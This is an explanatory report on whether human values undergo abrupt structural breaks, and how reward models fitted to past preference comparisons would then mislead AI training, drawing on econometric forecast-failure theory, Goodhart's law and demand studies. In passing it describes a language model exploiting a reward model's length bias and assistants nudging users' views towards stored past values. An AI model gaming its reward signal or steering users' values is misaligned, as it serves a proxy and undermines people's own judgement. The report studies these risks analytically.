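# Structural breaks in human values and the risk of extrapolating learned preferences

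## What does a learned value model assume about time?

A value model is any model fitted to human choices or judgements and used to predict or score what people want. AI developers often use one to train their systems. To build it, they show people pairs of options, record which option each person picks, and fit a model that turns the picks into scores. The trained system acts after people made these choices, sometimes years after. If what people want has changed by then, the scores are out of date.

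Economists have the same trouble with their forecasts. They call an abrupt, lasting change in the process that produces their data a structural break, and they have spent decades studying how breaks ruin forecasts, how to find them and how to recover. Does any of that work apply to human values? Do values ever shift abruptly, particularly after a new technology spreads? If they do, what happens to an AI system that keeps extrapolating from the preferences people had before?

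### From comparisons to scores

The main example of a value model is the reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score an AI system's output. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect human comparisons of its answers and train a reward model on them. Finally, they have the language model write new answers, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now combine RLHF with other stages of training, such as training on tasks with checkable answers, but it is still the main method for training style and preferences that are hard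 to quantify.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual dataset as a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the answer a person preferred and the answer that person rejected. Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The preferred answer may be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the alternative.

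To get from triples to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(A)$ is the score of option A, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model a proxy and not "an absolute measurement device".

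Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

and training adjusts the network to lower the average. If the network scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it has the two the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is 2.13. Statisticians will recognise this as logistic regression on differences between scores.

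In the last step, developers adjust the language model to maximise its expected score, minus a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Some skip the separate reward network and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization. This method still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, so any assumptions the formula makes about time apply there too.

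### A formula without a date

The triple, the formula and the loss don't include a date, so a comparison from three years ago has the same weight in the average as one from last week. This is harmless if the distribution of the data stays the same over time, an assumption statisticians call stationarity.

In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) identify stationarity, the assumption that preferences stay the same over time, as a key assumption of current preference training. They write that when preferences do change, the changes "appear as label noise".

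Suppose 900 people compare A with B, and 90% choose A. After some event, another 100 people make the same comparison, and only 10% choose A. The maximum-likelihood fit sets the predicted probability of choosing A to the pooled share, 820 out of 1,000 or 82%, which is a score gap of about 1.5 in A's favour. But a person asked today would have only a 10% chance of choosing A. The reversal can't be detected from the fitted score, because the score would be the same if preferences had never changed and 82% of people had chosen A throughout. With 500 people on each side of the event, the fitted gap would be zero, and the model would describe the population as indifferent between A and B, even though 90% chose A before the event and 90% chose B after it.

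More data of the same kind probably wouldn't help. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) cites a result that when labellers disagree, a single Bradley-Terry fit converges, even with infinitely many samples, to a sort of election result in which an option's standing depends on how often it beats the others. If we treat people before and after a break as two groups of labellers, the fit should blend their preferences in the same way. This is an inference, since the result covers differences between people rather than changes over time.

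Son and colleagues add time to the reward model by writing the score as $r(x, a, t)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ the answer and $t$ the time at which the person gave the judgement. The ordinary reward model is the special case in which $r$ does not depend on $t$. Once each judgement is dated, developers can give older ones less weight.

New models tend to come with new labels, which is somewhat reassuring. Lambert reports that developers want comparisons of answers from their current family of models, because each model has its own writing habits. But collecting these comparisons can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and many teams instead use existing reward models or have another AI system do the judging. AI judgements also seem to go out of date, since the judge's own training data stop at some point. Nobody outside the leading companies knows what mix of human and AI judgements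 went into the latest models, or how old the human judgements are.

### Breaks, location shifts and drift

A household's electricity use gives an example of each way in which stationarity can fail.

A structural break is an abrupt, lasting change in the parameters of the process that produces the data. For example, after a family replaces its gas boiler with an electric heat pump, its electricity use rises whenever the temperature drops, whereas before it depended little on the weather.

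A location shift is a structural break in the long-run mean of the quantity being predicted. For example, when a family buys an electric car and charges it at home, its average daily electricity use jumps and stays up. Forecasts based on the old average will then be consistently too low.

Drift is gradual change in the parameters. For example, as a freezer's seals wear out, it draws slightly more power each year.

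In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind build the same distinction into a simulation of people and their AI assistants. They represent the values that suit a society's current conditions as a point in space. In one version the point takes a small random step at each moment, which is drift. In the other it occasionally jumps by a distance the researchers set much larger than the ordinary step. They give an ageing population as an example of slow change and rapid technological breakthroughs as one cause of jumps. The researchers built the jumps into the simulation, so the jumps are a modelling choice and not a finding.

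For a value model, slow drift and a large break differ mostly in which labels remain usable. Under slow drift, last month's labels are nearly right, and a model that developers refit regularly never falls far behind. After a large break, last month's labels can be as wrong as those from five years ago if both come from before the change point, the date of the break. Using recent data then doesn't help until enough of them come from after that date.

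### Choices, opinions and values

So far, this report has used "preferences" for several things that can change separately. The most specific is a stated choice, such as picking patient A over patient B for the only available kidney. A policy opinion, such as the view that hospitals should give heavy drinkers lower priority, is more general. An underlying value, such as fairness or saving lives, is more general still.

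The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose own summary of the theory is Schwartz (2022), draws the line between the upper levels by scope. Values transcend specific actions and situations, whereas attitudes and norms usually concern a particular action, object or situation. The European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023) gives honesty and obedience as examples: either can matter at work, at school, among friends or with strangers. (Reinforcement learning has an unrelated technical use of the word, in which a "value" is a numerical estimate of future reward. Papers on RLHF often use both senses without saying which.)

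People's choices can change considerably even when their values don't. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked just over 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of three to five sessions within two weeks. The patients differed in features such as years on the waiting list, past drinking and number of dependent children. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the trade-offs were harder.

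Carelessness doesn't explain all of the changed answers. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, the models differed more the further apart the sessions were, and some participants seemed to have settled on a simpler rule that used fewer of the patients' features. Still, probably few of them changed what they care about within a fortnight. Ordinary labellers may well change their answers more often than these participants did, because over 1,400 people started the study and the analysis kept only those who passed every attention check and finished at least three sessions.

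Reward models sit at the lowest level. They are trained on choices, so a developer has to infer anything about values. Research on value alignment tends to skip that step. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers on the subject and found that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, a change in choices doesn't by itself establish a change in the values behind them.

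### Why new technology is the case to worry about

A technological transition is the spread of a technology that changes which options people have or what they must give up to take them. It threatens a value model in two ways.

People's priorities may change after a model has learned them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises research on what philosophers call technomoral change, the idea that technology and values evolve together and that a new technology can reorder people's priorities. This sometimes causes open controversy, but the new priorities can also become routine with hardly any public debate. Quiet change is harder for a developer to deal with, because there would be no obvious reason to collect new labels.

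New technology also creates options that no past comparison covers. Before surgeons could transplant kidneys, nobody had to choose between two patients for one organ. A value model fitted to the choices of 1940 would have had no such comparison in its data. A reward network would still score the new option, extrapolating from whatever past options it resembled.

AI assistants are also a technology of this sort, and they may influence the values that developers are trying to model. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing with the help of an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy issues. In their own simulation, an assistant pulls its user's values towards its stored model of what that user valued in the past. If real assistants do anything similar, an outdated value model would slow the change in values that made it outdated, and the stationarity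 assumption would look more accurate than it is.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) distinguishes the normative problem of deciding what an AI system should aim at, the epistemic problem of finding out what people want, and the "dynamic" problem that arises when the target changes. This report's central question is a case of the dynamic problem. If a technological transition abruptly changes what people value, how inaccurate does a value model fitted beforehand become, how soon could anyone detect the error, and what should the system do until then?

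Few studies directly address structural breaks in values. Keswani and colleagues criticize common alignment methods for largely neglecting change over time, and the work that does consider it stops short of real breaks in real people's values. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey, treats temporal change as a separate challenge, but the common thread it finds in one group of studies is responsiveness to gradual changes in norms and expectations. Son and colleagues test sudden changes by switching from one reward model to another partway through the labelling. *PEARL* (2026), which proposes a method for selectively forgetting outdated preferences, includes a simulation that reverses every user's preferences at once, so that the best candidates become the worst. Experiments like these can show whether an algorithm copes with a break of known date and size. With real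 people, it is unknown whether a break occurred, when it occurred, or how large it was.

Economists have faced that situation for much longer. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) reviews what they have learned about forecast failure, meaning forecasts much worse than a model's fit to past data would suggest. Structural breaks, especially location shifts, cause such failure, while a mismatch between the model and the process it describes rarely does so by itself.

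## Why do forecasts fail after a structural break?

Every economic model leaves things out, yet the resulting mismatch between the model and the process it describes does surprisingly little damage to forecasts. David Hendry, an econometrician at Oxford, worked out the reason with Michael Clements, Jennifer Castle and others from the late 1990s onwards. They assumed that every forecasting model is wrong in ways the forecaster doesn't know about and that the economy sometimes shifts without warning, then asked which mistakes cause forecasts to fail.

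Forecast failure differs from poor forecasting. Clements and Hendry (2008) point out in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* that forecasts of a volatile series may be poor but no worse than the model's past fit suggested. In the kidney study described earlier, Keswani and colleagues found that preference models had higher error rates for participants whose answers were unstable. Because this finding compares participants with stable and unstable answers, by itself it is evidence of poor prediction rather than of failure.

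### What a model can safely leave out

Suppose a quantity $y$ follows

$$y = \theta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i\,(z_i - \kappa_i) + \varepsilon$$

The $z_i$ are the influences on $y$, $\kappa_i$ is the average of $z_i$, $\beta_i$ is the strength of its effect, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with a mean of zero. Each influence enters as a deviation from its average, so the sum averages zero and $\theta_0$ is the long-run mean of $y$.

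For example, let $y$ be a household's daily electricity use. It averages 10 kilowatt-hours, and rises by half a kilowatt-hour for each degree colder than usual. A forecaster who doesn't consider the weather predicts 10 every day. When it is 6 degrees colder than usual her forecast is 3 too low, and when it is 6 degrees warmer it is 3 too high. Her errors average zero. They are larger than those of a forecaster who checks the temperature, but they were just as large in the past data, so they would not surprise anyone who had looked at her record. Castle and colleagues show that this holds for any set of omitted variables as long as the process is stationary.

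Now the family buys an electric car, and average use jumps to 17. Write the new mean as $\theta_0^*$. A forecaster who knew the old process exactly, weather and all, makes an average error of

$$E[y - \hat{y}] = \theta_0^* - \theta_0 = 7$$

Her forecasts will be too low by 7 on average, both tomorrow and next month, until she changes her estimate of $\theta_0$. Her perfect knowledge of the past doesn't reduce this bias, and the forecaster who ignored the weather has the same one.

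Suppose instead that the family installs a heat pump along with enough insulation to keep the average at 10. Use now rises by 1.5 kilowatt-hours per degree rather than 0.5. On the day that is 6 degrees colder than usual the old model is 6 too low, and on the day that is 6 degrees warmer it is 6 too high. The forecasts are less accurate than before, but they aren't systematically wrong in either direction. Castle and colleagues get the same result when every $\beta_i$ and every $\kappa_i$ changes and only $\theta_0$ stays put. (For the $\kappa_i$ this requires the forecaster to measure deviations from the new averages. If she keeps subtracting the old ones, she adds a bias of her own.)

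Misspecification can bias forecasts even without a structural break. A model with no intercept, or one that omits a trend in the data, will get the mean wrong. But most omissions add noise to forecasts rather than bias.

### Why the forecasts keep returning to the old mean

Many economic models also use the last value of a series to predict the next one. In the simplest case,

$$x_t = \theta + \rho\,(x_{t-1} - \theta) + \varepsilon_t$$

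If $\rho$ is 0.8, the model predicts that a fifth of any gap between $x$ and its long-run mean $\theta$ will close each period. Economists call this an equilibrium-correction model. The class includes ordinary regressions and most of the systems that forecasters use for whole economies.

The pull towards $\theta$ is useful while $\theta$ is right. After a location shift, the model treats the new level as a temporary departure from the old mean, so it keeps predicting a rebound. Suppose the mean falls from 50 to about 17 and $\rho$ falls from 0.8 to 0.4. In the first period, $x$ drops to 30 on average, while the model predicts 50. In the next period, the model starts from 30 and predicts a partial recovery to 34, but $x$ falls to 22. It then predicts 28, and $x$ falls to 19. The error shrinks from 20 to 12 to about 9, and eventually settles at nearly 7.

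These figures follow from a simulation in Hendry and Mizon's *Forecasting from Structural Econometric Models* (2012), which halved $\rho$ in several versions of the same process. The long-run mean of that process depended on $\rho$, an intercept and a single outside influence, $z$.

| What changed | Long-run mean | Forecasts after the break |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ halved; intercept 0, $z$ averages 0 | 0, then 0 | Hardly affected |
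| $\rho$ halved; intercept 10, $z$ averages 0 | 50, then 17 | Failed badly |
| $\rho$ halved; intercept 0, $z$ averages 10 | 50, then 17 | Failed badly, even with future values of $z$ known |
| $\rho$ halved and intercept raised from 10 to 50; $z$ averages 10 but the model omits it | 100, then 100 | No failure |

The model in the last row has the most wrong with it, since it lacks a relevant variable and both of its own parameters are badly out of date. It still forecasts well because the changes happen to cancel in the mean. Each row uses a single random draw of 50 observations, but Hendry and Mizon also derive the result algebraically. They list every source of forecast error in a model of this type and show that only the change in the long-run mean produces a lasting bias, provided the forecaster has dealt with earlier breaks and has accurate current data.

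Clements and Hendry found the same contrast in a system of two variables. When they changed all of its intercepts and feedback parameters by between 30 and 100 times the standard deviation of the noise but kept the long-run means fixed, the data looked almost identical to data with no break. Moving the means by three standard deviations changed the data drastically.

Clements and Hendry's example from real data resembles a technological transition, because a new product changed what an old choice cost people. Until 1984, British current accounts paid no interest. Banks then introduced accounts that did, and people began to hold far more money in them. Clements and Hendry describe a model of M1, a measure of cash and current-account money, whose main equation had stayed constant for almost a decade. From mid-1985 to mid-1989, the model predicted falls in real M1 during the fastest rise on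 record, and nearly all of the outcomes lay outside its 95% forecast intervals. It had no variable for the interest that current accounts paid, and no test on the earlier data could have exposed the omission, because that interest had always been zero.

### The 2008 recession

Castle and colleagues tested the theory on British GDP. They fitted models to data from 1958 to 2007 and used them to predict year-on-year growth one quarter ahead, from the start of 2008 to the middle of 2011.

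An autoregression, which predicts growth from its own recent values, gave forecasts that were 1.13 percentage points too high on average. Its root mean square error, which measures the typical size of a forecast error, was 1.65 points. When the researchers added each quarter's error to the next quarter's forecast, the average error fell to 0.10 points and the root mean square error to 0.98. This correction is one of several robust forecasting devices, which are somewhat less precise in normal times but recover faster after a break.

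Richer models did worse. Forecasts from a vector autoregression, which also used inflation and interest rates, were 1.21 points too high on average, with a typical miss of 2.04 points. Forecasts from a version that allowed for breaks in the earlier data were 1.95 points too high on average, with a typical miss of 2.62 points, the worst result of the 13 methods. The models without a robust correction had fitted the past most closely.

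Removing the bias didn't always make forecasts much more accurate. The crudest method, predicting that growth would stay at last quarter's rate, was only 0.11 points too high on average, but its typical miss of 1.61 points was hardly better than the plain autoregression's. These results illustrate the theory well but are a weak test of it, because they cover one recession and at most 14 forecasts, made afterwards from figures released in 2011 rather than from those available at the time.

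Unemployment, by contrast, was easy to forecast through the same recession. In the early 1990s a 2% fall in GDP had pushed unemployment from 7% to 10%. In 2008–9 GDP fell by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. An ordinary model gave the best forecasts for 2009 to 2014, and adding a robust correction made them worse. Castle and colleagues suggest that a shift in interest rates largely cancelled the shift in economic growth, so the mean of unemployment barely moved. A large break in the conditions around a variable therefore doesn't guarantee a break in the variable itself. The same may be true of preferences, since a technology could change people's lives a great deal without changing a particular choice.

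### Today's best guess about tomorrow

Statisticians' standard choice for the best forecast is the conditional expectation, which is the average of the possible outcomes given everything known today. Statisticians have proved that its errors average zero, so how can a forecaster who uses it be wrong in the same direction for years?

Hendry and Mizon, in *Unpredictability in Economic Analysis, Econometric Modeling and Forecasting*, trace the problem to a missing date. An average has to be taken over some distribution, and the only one available today is today's. If the mean of a variable $\epsilon$ is $\mu_t$ today and moves to $\mu_{t+1}$ tomorrow, then

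$$E_{D_t}[\epsilon_{t+1}] = \mu_t \qquad \text{but} \qquad E_{D_{t+1}}[\epsilon_{t+1}] = \mu_{t+1}$$

where $D_t$ is the distribution at time $t$. The textbook proof shows that errors average zero under $D_t$. Tomorrow's outcome comes from $D_{t+1}$. VoxEU's *Why DSGEs crash during crises*, a column by the same two economists, gives the example of a coin. The chance of heads tomorrow is 50%, unless someone swaps the coin overnight for a trick one that lands heads 60% of the time. The person who said 50% reasoned correctly about the wrong coin.

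Hendry and Mizon distinguish the unpredictability caused by location shifts from two more familiar kinds. One is ordinary randomness, as with dice. The other is a rare extreme draw from an unchanged distribution, usually called a black swan. Extreme draws seldom come in a row. For any distribution with finite variance, the probability that two successive independent draws are each ten standard deviations from the mean is below one in 10,000. After a location shift, outcome after outcome looks extreme by the old standard because all of them are normal by the new one. For example, the average age at death in rich countries has risen from around 40 some centuries ago to around 80 now, so deaths at 80 are now normal.

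Hendry and Mizon prove that forecasting from fewer variables makes predictions less accurate but doesn't bias them, as long as the distribution stays the same. Not knowing that the distribution has shifted does bias them. Similarly, adding more comparisons from before a break should reduce the random part of a value model's error but not the bias.

Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, goes much further, concluding that five well-known theorems about conditional expectations have no relevance to the real world. That seems too strong, since the theorems are fine in the long stretches between breaks. Other economists also objected that Hendry and Mizon had aimed their criticism too widely. Their column criticized the DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) model, which many central banks use. A blog post, *[nerdy] Reply to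 Hendry and Mizon*, responds that the problem lies with versions whose parameters and variances are fixed, and that a lay reader might wrongly think it catastrophic for the whole approach. This is a fair point about economics, but a model with changing parameters can only estimate their new values from data that arrive after the break, so its forecasts will also be wrong for a while unless it can predict the shift.

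### The same error in a value model

None of these economists studied preference data, so what follows is an inference from their results. In machine learning, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) similarly claims that if a population's preferences move outside the range seen in training, a static reward model gets worse, and only retraining on new preference data restores it. This claim doesn't indicate the size or direction of the error, but a small example can illustrate both.

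Suppose people choose between digital services according to

$$\text{score} = \text{convenience} - w \times \text{privacy loss}$$

where $w$ is the weight they put on privacy. In each comparison, the convenient option has one unit more convenience than the private option and one unit more privacy loss. The private option's score is therefore higher by $w - 1$, and under the Bradley-Terry model its share of the choices is $\sigma(w - 1)$.

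When $w$ is 0.5, 38% of people choose the private option. A developer collects comparisons and fits a model that reproduces this share exactly. Then $w$ rises to 1.5, and 62% choose the private option. The model still predicts 38%, which is about 24 percentage points too low. It will make the same error every time people face this choice, just as the household forecaster was 7 kilowatt-hours too low every day.

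The weight $w$ is a slope, like the $\beta_i$, and in the theory changes in slopes add noise without bias only if each influence is measured from its own average. Here the gap in privacy loss is one unit in every comparison, so its average isn't zero, and a change in its weight moves the mean. Similarly, in Hendry and Mizon's simulation, halving $\rho$ had almost no effect when the averages were zero, but moved the mean from 50 to 17 when they weren't.

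This has an awkward consequence for anyone checking a value model. Suppose the developer shuffles each pair, so that the private option comes first half the time, and tracks how often people choose whichever option comes first. Before the break the answer is 50%. After the break it is still 50%, and the model's errors of plus and minus 24.5 points cancel out. The error reappears as soon as the developer sorts the pairs by which option is more private. It also appears in the model's accuracy, since the option it favours used to match 62% of people's choices and now matches 38%. (Formal tests for breaks come later.)

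### Why an optimiser does worse than a forecaster

So far the value model has only made predictions. AI developers use it to choose, and here the analogy with forecasting breaks down.

In principle, people should judge a forecast by how good the decisions based on it are. Clements and Hendry (2010), in *Forecasting from Mis-specified Models in the Presence of Unanticipated Location Shifts*, explain that macroeconomists rarely do this because they would need to know how bad each possible error would be for each user. They mostly use the average squared error instead, which counts every forecast equally. The theory of forecast failure is built around this measure. A system that picks the highest-scoring option isn't affected equally by every error, because it acts only on the score of the option it picks.

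Consider four ways to organise a week, with convenience and privacy loss both measured from their averages.

| Option | Convenience | Privacy loss | Score at $w = 0.5$ | Score at $w = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant that reads all of a user's messages | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Assistant that runs only on the user's phone | 1 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Shared online calendar | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
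| Paper diary | −4 | −2 | −3 | −1 |

The average score is 0 both before and after the break. The old model would therefore forecast the average score without error, and the change in $w$ would count as harmless under forecast-failure theory. But an optimiser using the old model picks the assistant that reads everything. The old model predicts a score of 2.5 for this assistant, but its actual score is now −0.5, which is worse than picking at random. In Bradley-Terry terms, the share of people who would prefer this assistant to an average option falls from 92% to 38%.

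In general, the old model overrates an option by the change in $w$ times the option's privacy loss. This error averages zero across all options, but it is large for those with the largest privacy loss, which could easily have had the highest scores while $w$ was low.

How bad this is depends on whether convenience and privacy loss go together. If they are unrelated, the options with the highest old scores tend to be both convenient and private, so they remain good choices at the new weight. If the two have the same variance and follow a normal distribution, their correlation has to exceed 0.875 for options with higher old scores to have lower new scores on average. This demanding condition is more likely to hold among mature products, whose designers have already made the improvements that don't reduce privacy.

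How extreme the errors can get also matters. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when someone optimises a measure that differs from the true goal, the result depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the two. Pushing the measure too far may merely be useless for the goal, but it can be harmful when very large gaps are common enough (a long tail). In the privacy example, the gap is proportional to privacy loss. This suggests that an outdated model would be most dangerous if a few of the available options were extremely invasive.

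Goodhart's law is the observation, which the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several ways in which this happens. The closest to a structural break is what they call a change in regime. A proxy $M$ stands in for a goal $G$, and the relationship between them is different beyond some threshold $a$:

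$$G = \begin{cases} M + x & \text{if } M \le a \\ M + y & \text{if } M > a \end{cases}$$

Someone who has only seen cases where $M$ is below $a$ can learn the relationship there perfectly and still be wrong about cases above $a$. Selecting for a high $M$ favors those cases. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds the speeds it was designed for, so the usual relationship between measured speed and damage no longer holds.

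Their regimes are regions of options, whereas a structural break divides earlier dates from later ones. Replacing the condition $M \le a$ with "before the break" gives something very like a location shift, but they don't take that step. A developer can stay out of a bad region by optimising less. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this point about what it calls extremal Goodhart, where typical outputs avoid the problem but optimising too hard leads away from them. After a break in time, however, even typical outputs can have the wrong scores, as the 24.5-point error for an ordinary pair of options shows.

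A technological transition could undermine forecasts in two ways at once, by changing people's priorities and by creating new options. Reward models have trouble with unfamiliar options even when preferences are stable. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a reward model that learns that people tend to prefer longer answers, and a language model that writes needlessly long ones after being trained on it. Optimisation pushes the language model towards answers that the human comparisons give little information about, and amplifies any errors in the reward model's scores for those answers.

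Developers usually protect against this by penalizing a system for moving too far from the starting model. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that this limits how far the system drifts but doesn't correct an outdated reward. Suppose the starting model recommends each of the four options equally often, and the penalty (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model) has a weight of 1. A system trained on the old scores would recommend the assistant that reads everything 71% of the time and the one that stays on the phone 26% of the time. Its average score under people's new preferences would be 0.27, compared with −0.5 without the penalty and 2.2 with the same penalty and up-to-date scores.

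## How can a change in values be told from other changes?

In the privacy example, the weight people put on privacy rose from 0.5 to 1.5. This weight could be the product of how much people would mind if their messages leaked ($d$) and how likely they think a leak is ($\pi$). If so, it could have risen because people came to think a leak was more likely, even if they valued privacy no more than before.

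$$w = d \times \pi$$

Suppose $d$ is 5 and people put the chance of a leak at 10%, so $w$ is 0.5. Then a large company leaks its customers' messages, and people raise their estimate to 30%. This raises $w$ to 1.5, even though they would mind a leak exactly as much as before.

The old value model is equally wrong in both cases, but the remedy is different. If only $\pi$ has changed, the old comparisons are still good evidence about $d$, and people may return to their old choices when security improves. If $d$ has changed, the old comparisons are also misleading about choices where the risk hasn't changed. A developer could find out which has changed by stating the risk in the question. If people are told that the chance of a leak is 10% and choose as they used to, $d$ probably hasn't changed.

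### Economists who hold preferences fixed

When behaviour changes, economists usually look first for a change in people's circumstances. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the macroeconomist Robert Lucas applied this reasoning to criticise the large economic models of the time, an argument now called the Lucas critique. Their equations summarise people's decisions, and the best decision depends on what a person expects. When a government changes its policy, people revise their expectations and then their decisions, so the fitted equations stop holding.

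One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy new equipment. Firms have no reason to hurry if they think the credit is permanent, but if they expect it to end next year, they will buy sooner. Lucas calculated that a credit the government often offers but always withdraws quickly could raise the amount of equipment firms want by about seven times as much as a permanent one. This assumes that firms can adjust within a year, and he expected realistic delays to make the difference smaller. A model fitted to permanent tax changes would be badly wrong about how firms respond to the temporary credit, even though they want profit in both cases.

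Lucas concluded that a good forecasting record is no evidence that a model will correctly predict the effects of a new policy. In *On Selecting Policy Analysis Models by Forecast Accuracy*, Hendry and Mizon (1999) reach what they call "almost the opposite" conclusion, that a bad record doesn't show that the model is wrong about policy. For example, a model of taxes and benefits may correctly predict how much extra revenue a higher tax rate would raise, yet fail to forecast total revenue because consumer spending has shifted for some other reason. These claims are compatible, and together they make forecast errors rather poor evidence about values, because a value model can predict well without having learned what people care about and can predict badly even when its estimate of $d$ is right.

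Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, go further than Lucas. They propose that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain all differences in behaviour by prices and incomes, defined broadly enough to include time, skill and knowledge. Their hardest cases are habits that seem to change the person. For example, someone who listens to a lot of classical music usually wants more of it. Stigler and Becker explain this by saying that listening builds skill, so each further hour yields more appreciation. This lowers the price of appreciation, measured in time, and people consume more of a good when its price falls. Past heroin use instead raises the price of euphoria, and a user who is not very sensitive to that price will take more heroin while getting less euphoria.

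This explanation is ingenious, but nobody can observe the stock of listening skill directly. Stigler and Becker accept that their thesis can't be proved, and ask readers to judge it by how useful it is. They complain that economists have used changing tastes as "a convenient crutch" whenever their analysis gets stuck. The complaint is fair, but it can also apply to an invisible skill that grows with the behaviour it explains. Their advice works better as a rule that researchers should check prices, incomes and knowledge before concluding that people want something different.

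Other economists think institutions change what people want. Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, reviews evidence that markets and workplaces do this partly through the tasks people perform, the norms that benefit them in repeated dealings, and the way parents raise children. In an experiment he cites, Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks. In under four hours, the tasks changed both their attitudes to organising a work group and their more abstract values about the individual and society. Bowles admits that little of the evidence for these effects would convince a confirmed sceptic.

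Bowles offers a way to tell a new preference from a new incentive. A preference must help explain behaviour outside the setting in which the person acquired it. Suppose people get used to an assistant that reads all their messages. If they also become more relaxed about a colleague opening their letters, their attitude to privacy has probably changed. If they are as protective of their letters as before, they may simply find the assistant too convenient to give up. However, Bowles counts habits as preferences, so a change that passes this test may not be a change in values in Schwartz's narrower sense.

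### Did people go off beef?

Economists have long argued about whether Americans' taste in meat changed. From the mid-1970s, Americans ate less beef per person and more chicken. Several economists fitted demand equations to the data, found a structural break, and attributed it to worries about health. The meat industry spent money on promotion to win customers back, which makes sense if tastes changed. If chicken merely became cheaper, research into producing beef more cheaply might have been a better investment.

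In *Accounting for Changes in Tastes*, Chalfant and Alston (1987) doubted the health explanation. In both the United States and Australia, the real price of chicken had fallen while the real price of beef had risen. Pork consumption also fit the health explanation poorly. A move away from red meat should have reduced it in both countries, but it rose in Australia and hardly changed in the United States.

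They suspected that the equations had created the break. For example, a family that always spends $12 a week on chicken will go from buying 3 kilos to 4 when the price falls from $4 to $3 a kilo. If the price falls from $2 to $1 some years later, the family will go from 6 kilos to 12. An economist who fits a straight line to each period will find that a one-dollar price cut used to add 1 kilo and now adds 6. The family's spending rule hasn't changed, but its response to prices appears to have changed sharply because the economist fitted straight lines to a curve and prices moved to a steeper part of it.

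Alston and Chalfant (1991) report simulations in which this kind of mistake produced significant breaks in artificial data that contained none. They also fitted four standard demand models to 75 quarters of Australian data. Three showed highly significant trends in demand that prices and spending couldn't explain, while the fourth, the Rotterdam model, showed none. The three-to-one split is a poor guide to whether the trends were real, because in simulations one of the three models had a high probability of showing trends whether or not they existed, and the Rotterdam model was less likely to show them in either case.

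Value models could make the same mistake. A large neural network can fit curves, so assuming the wrong shape for the relationship is less of a worry than it was in 1975. But a reward model has no input for most of what a person gives up by choosing an option. If that changes and people choose differently as a result, the model can only treat the new choices as a change in how good the option is.

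### A test that needs no formula

Chalfant and Alston wanted to know whether *any* stable set of preferences could explain what people bought. They used an idea called revealed preference. If someone buys basket 1 when basket 2 was cheaper, she has shown that she prefers basket 1. If she later buys basket 2 when basket 1 was cheaper, she has contradicted herself. With prices $p$ and quantities $q$, the contradiction is

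$$p_1 \cdot q_2 < p_1 \cdot q_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_2 \cdot q_1 < p_2 \cdot q_2$$

Here is a family that contradicts itself:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of beef per kilo | $6 | $4 |
| Price of chicken per kilo | $4 | $6 |
| Family buys | 10 kg beef, 5 kg chicken | 5 kg beef, 10 kg chicken |
| Amount spent | $80 | $80 |
| Cost of the other year's basket | $70 | $70 |

The family chose the beef-heavy basket in year 1 and the chicken-heavy one in year 2, though each time it could have bought the other and kept $10. No single ranking of the two baskets explains both decisions. If the family knew what it was doing and the figures are right, its preferences changed.

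Suppose the prices were swapped, so that chicken cost $6 in year 1 and $4 in year 2, while beef went from $4 to $6. If the family bought the same baskets as before, each would cost $70 in the year they bought it and $80 in the other year. The contradiction would be gone, and cheaper chicken would be enough to explain the switch. This is closer to what happened in the real meat market.

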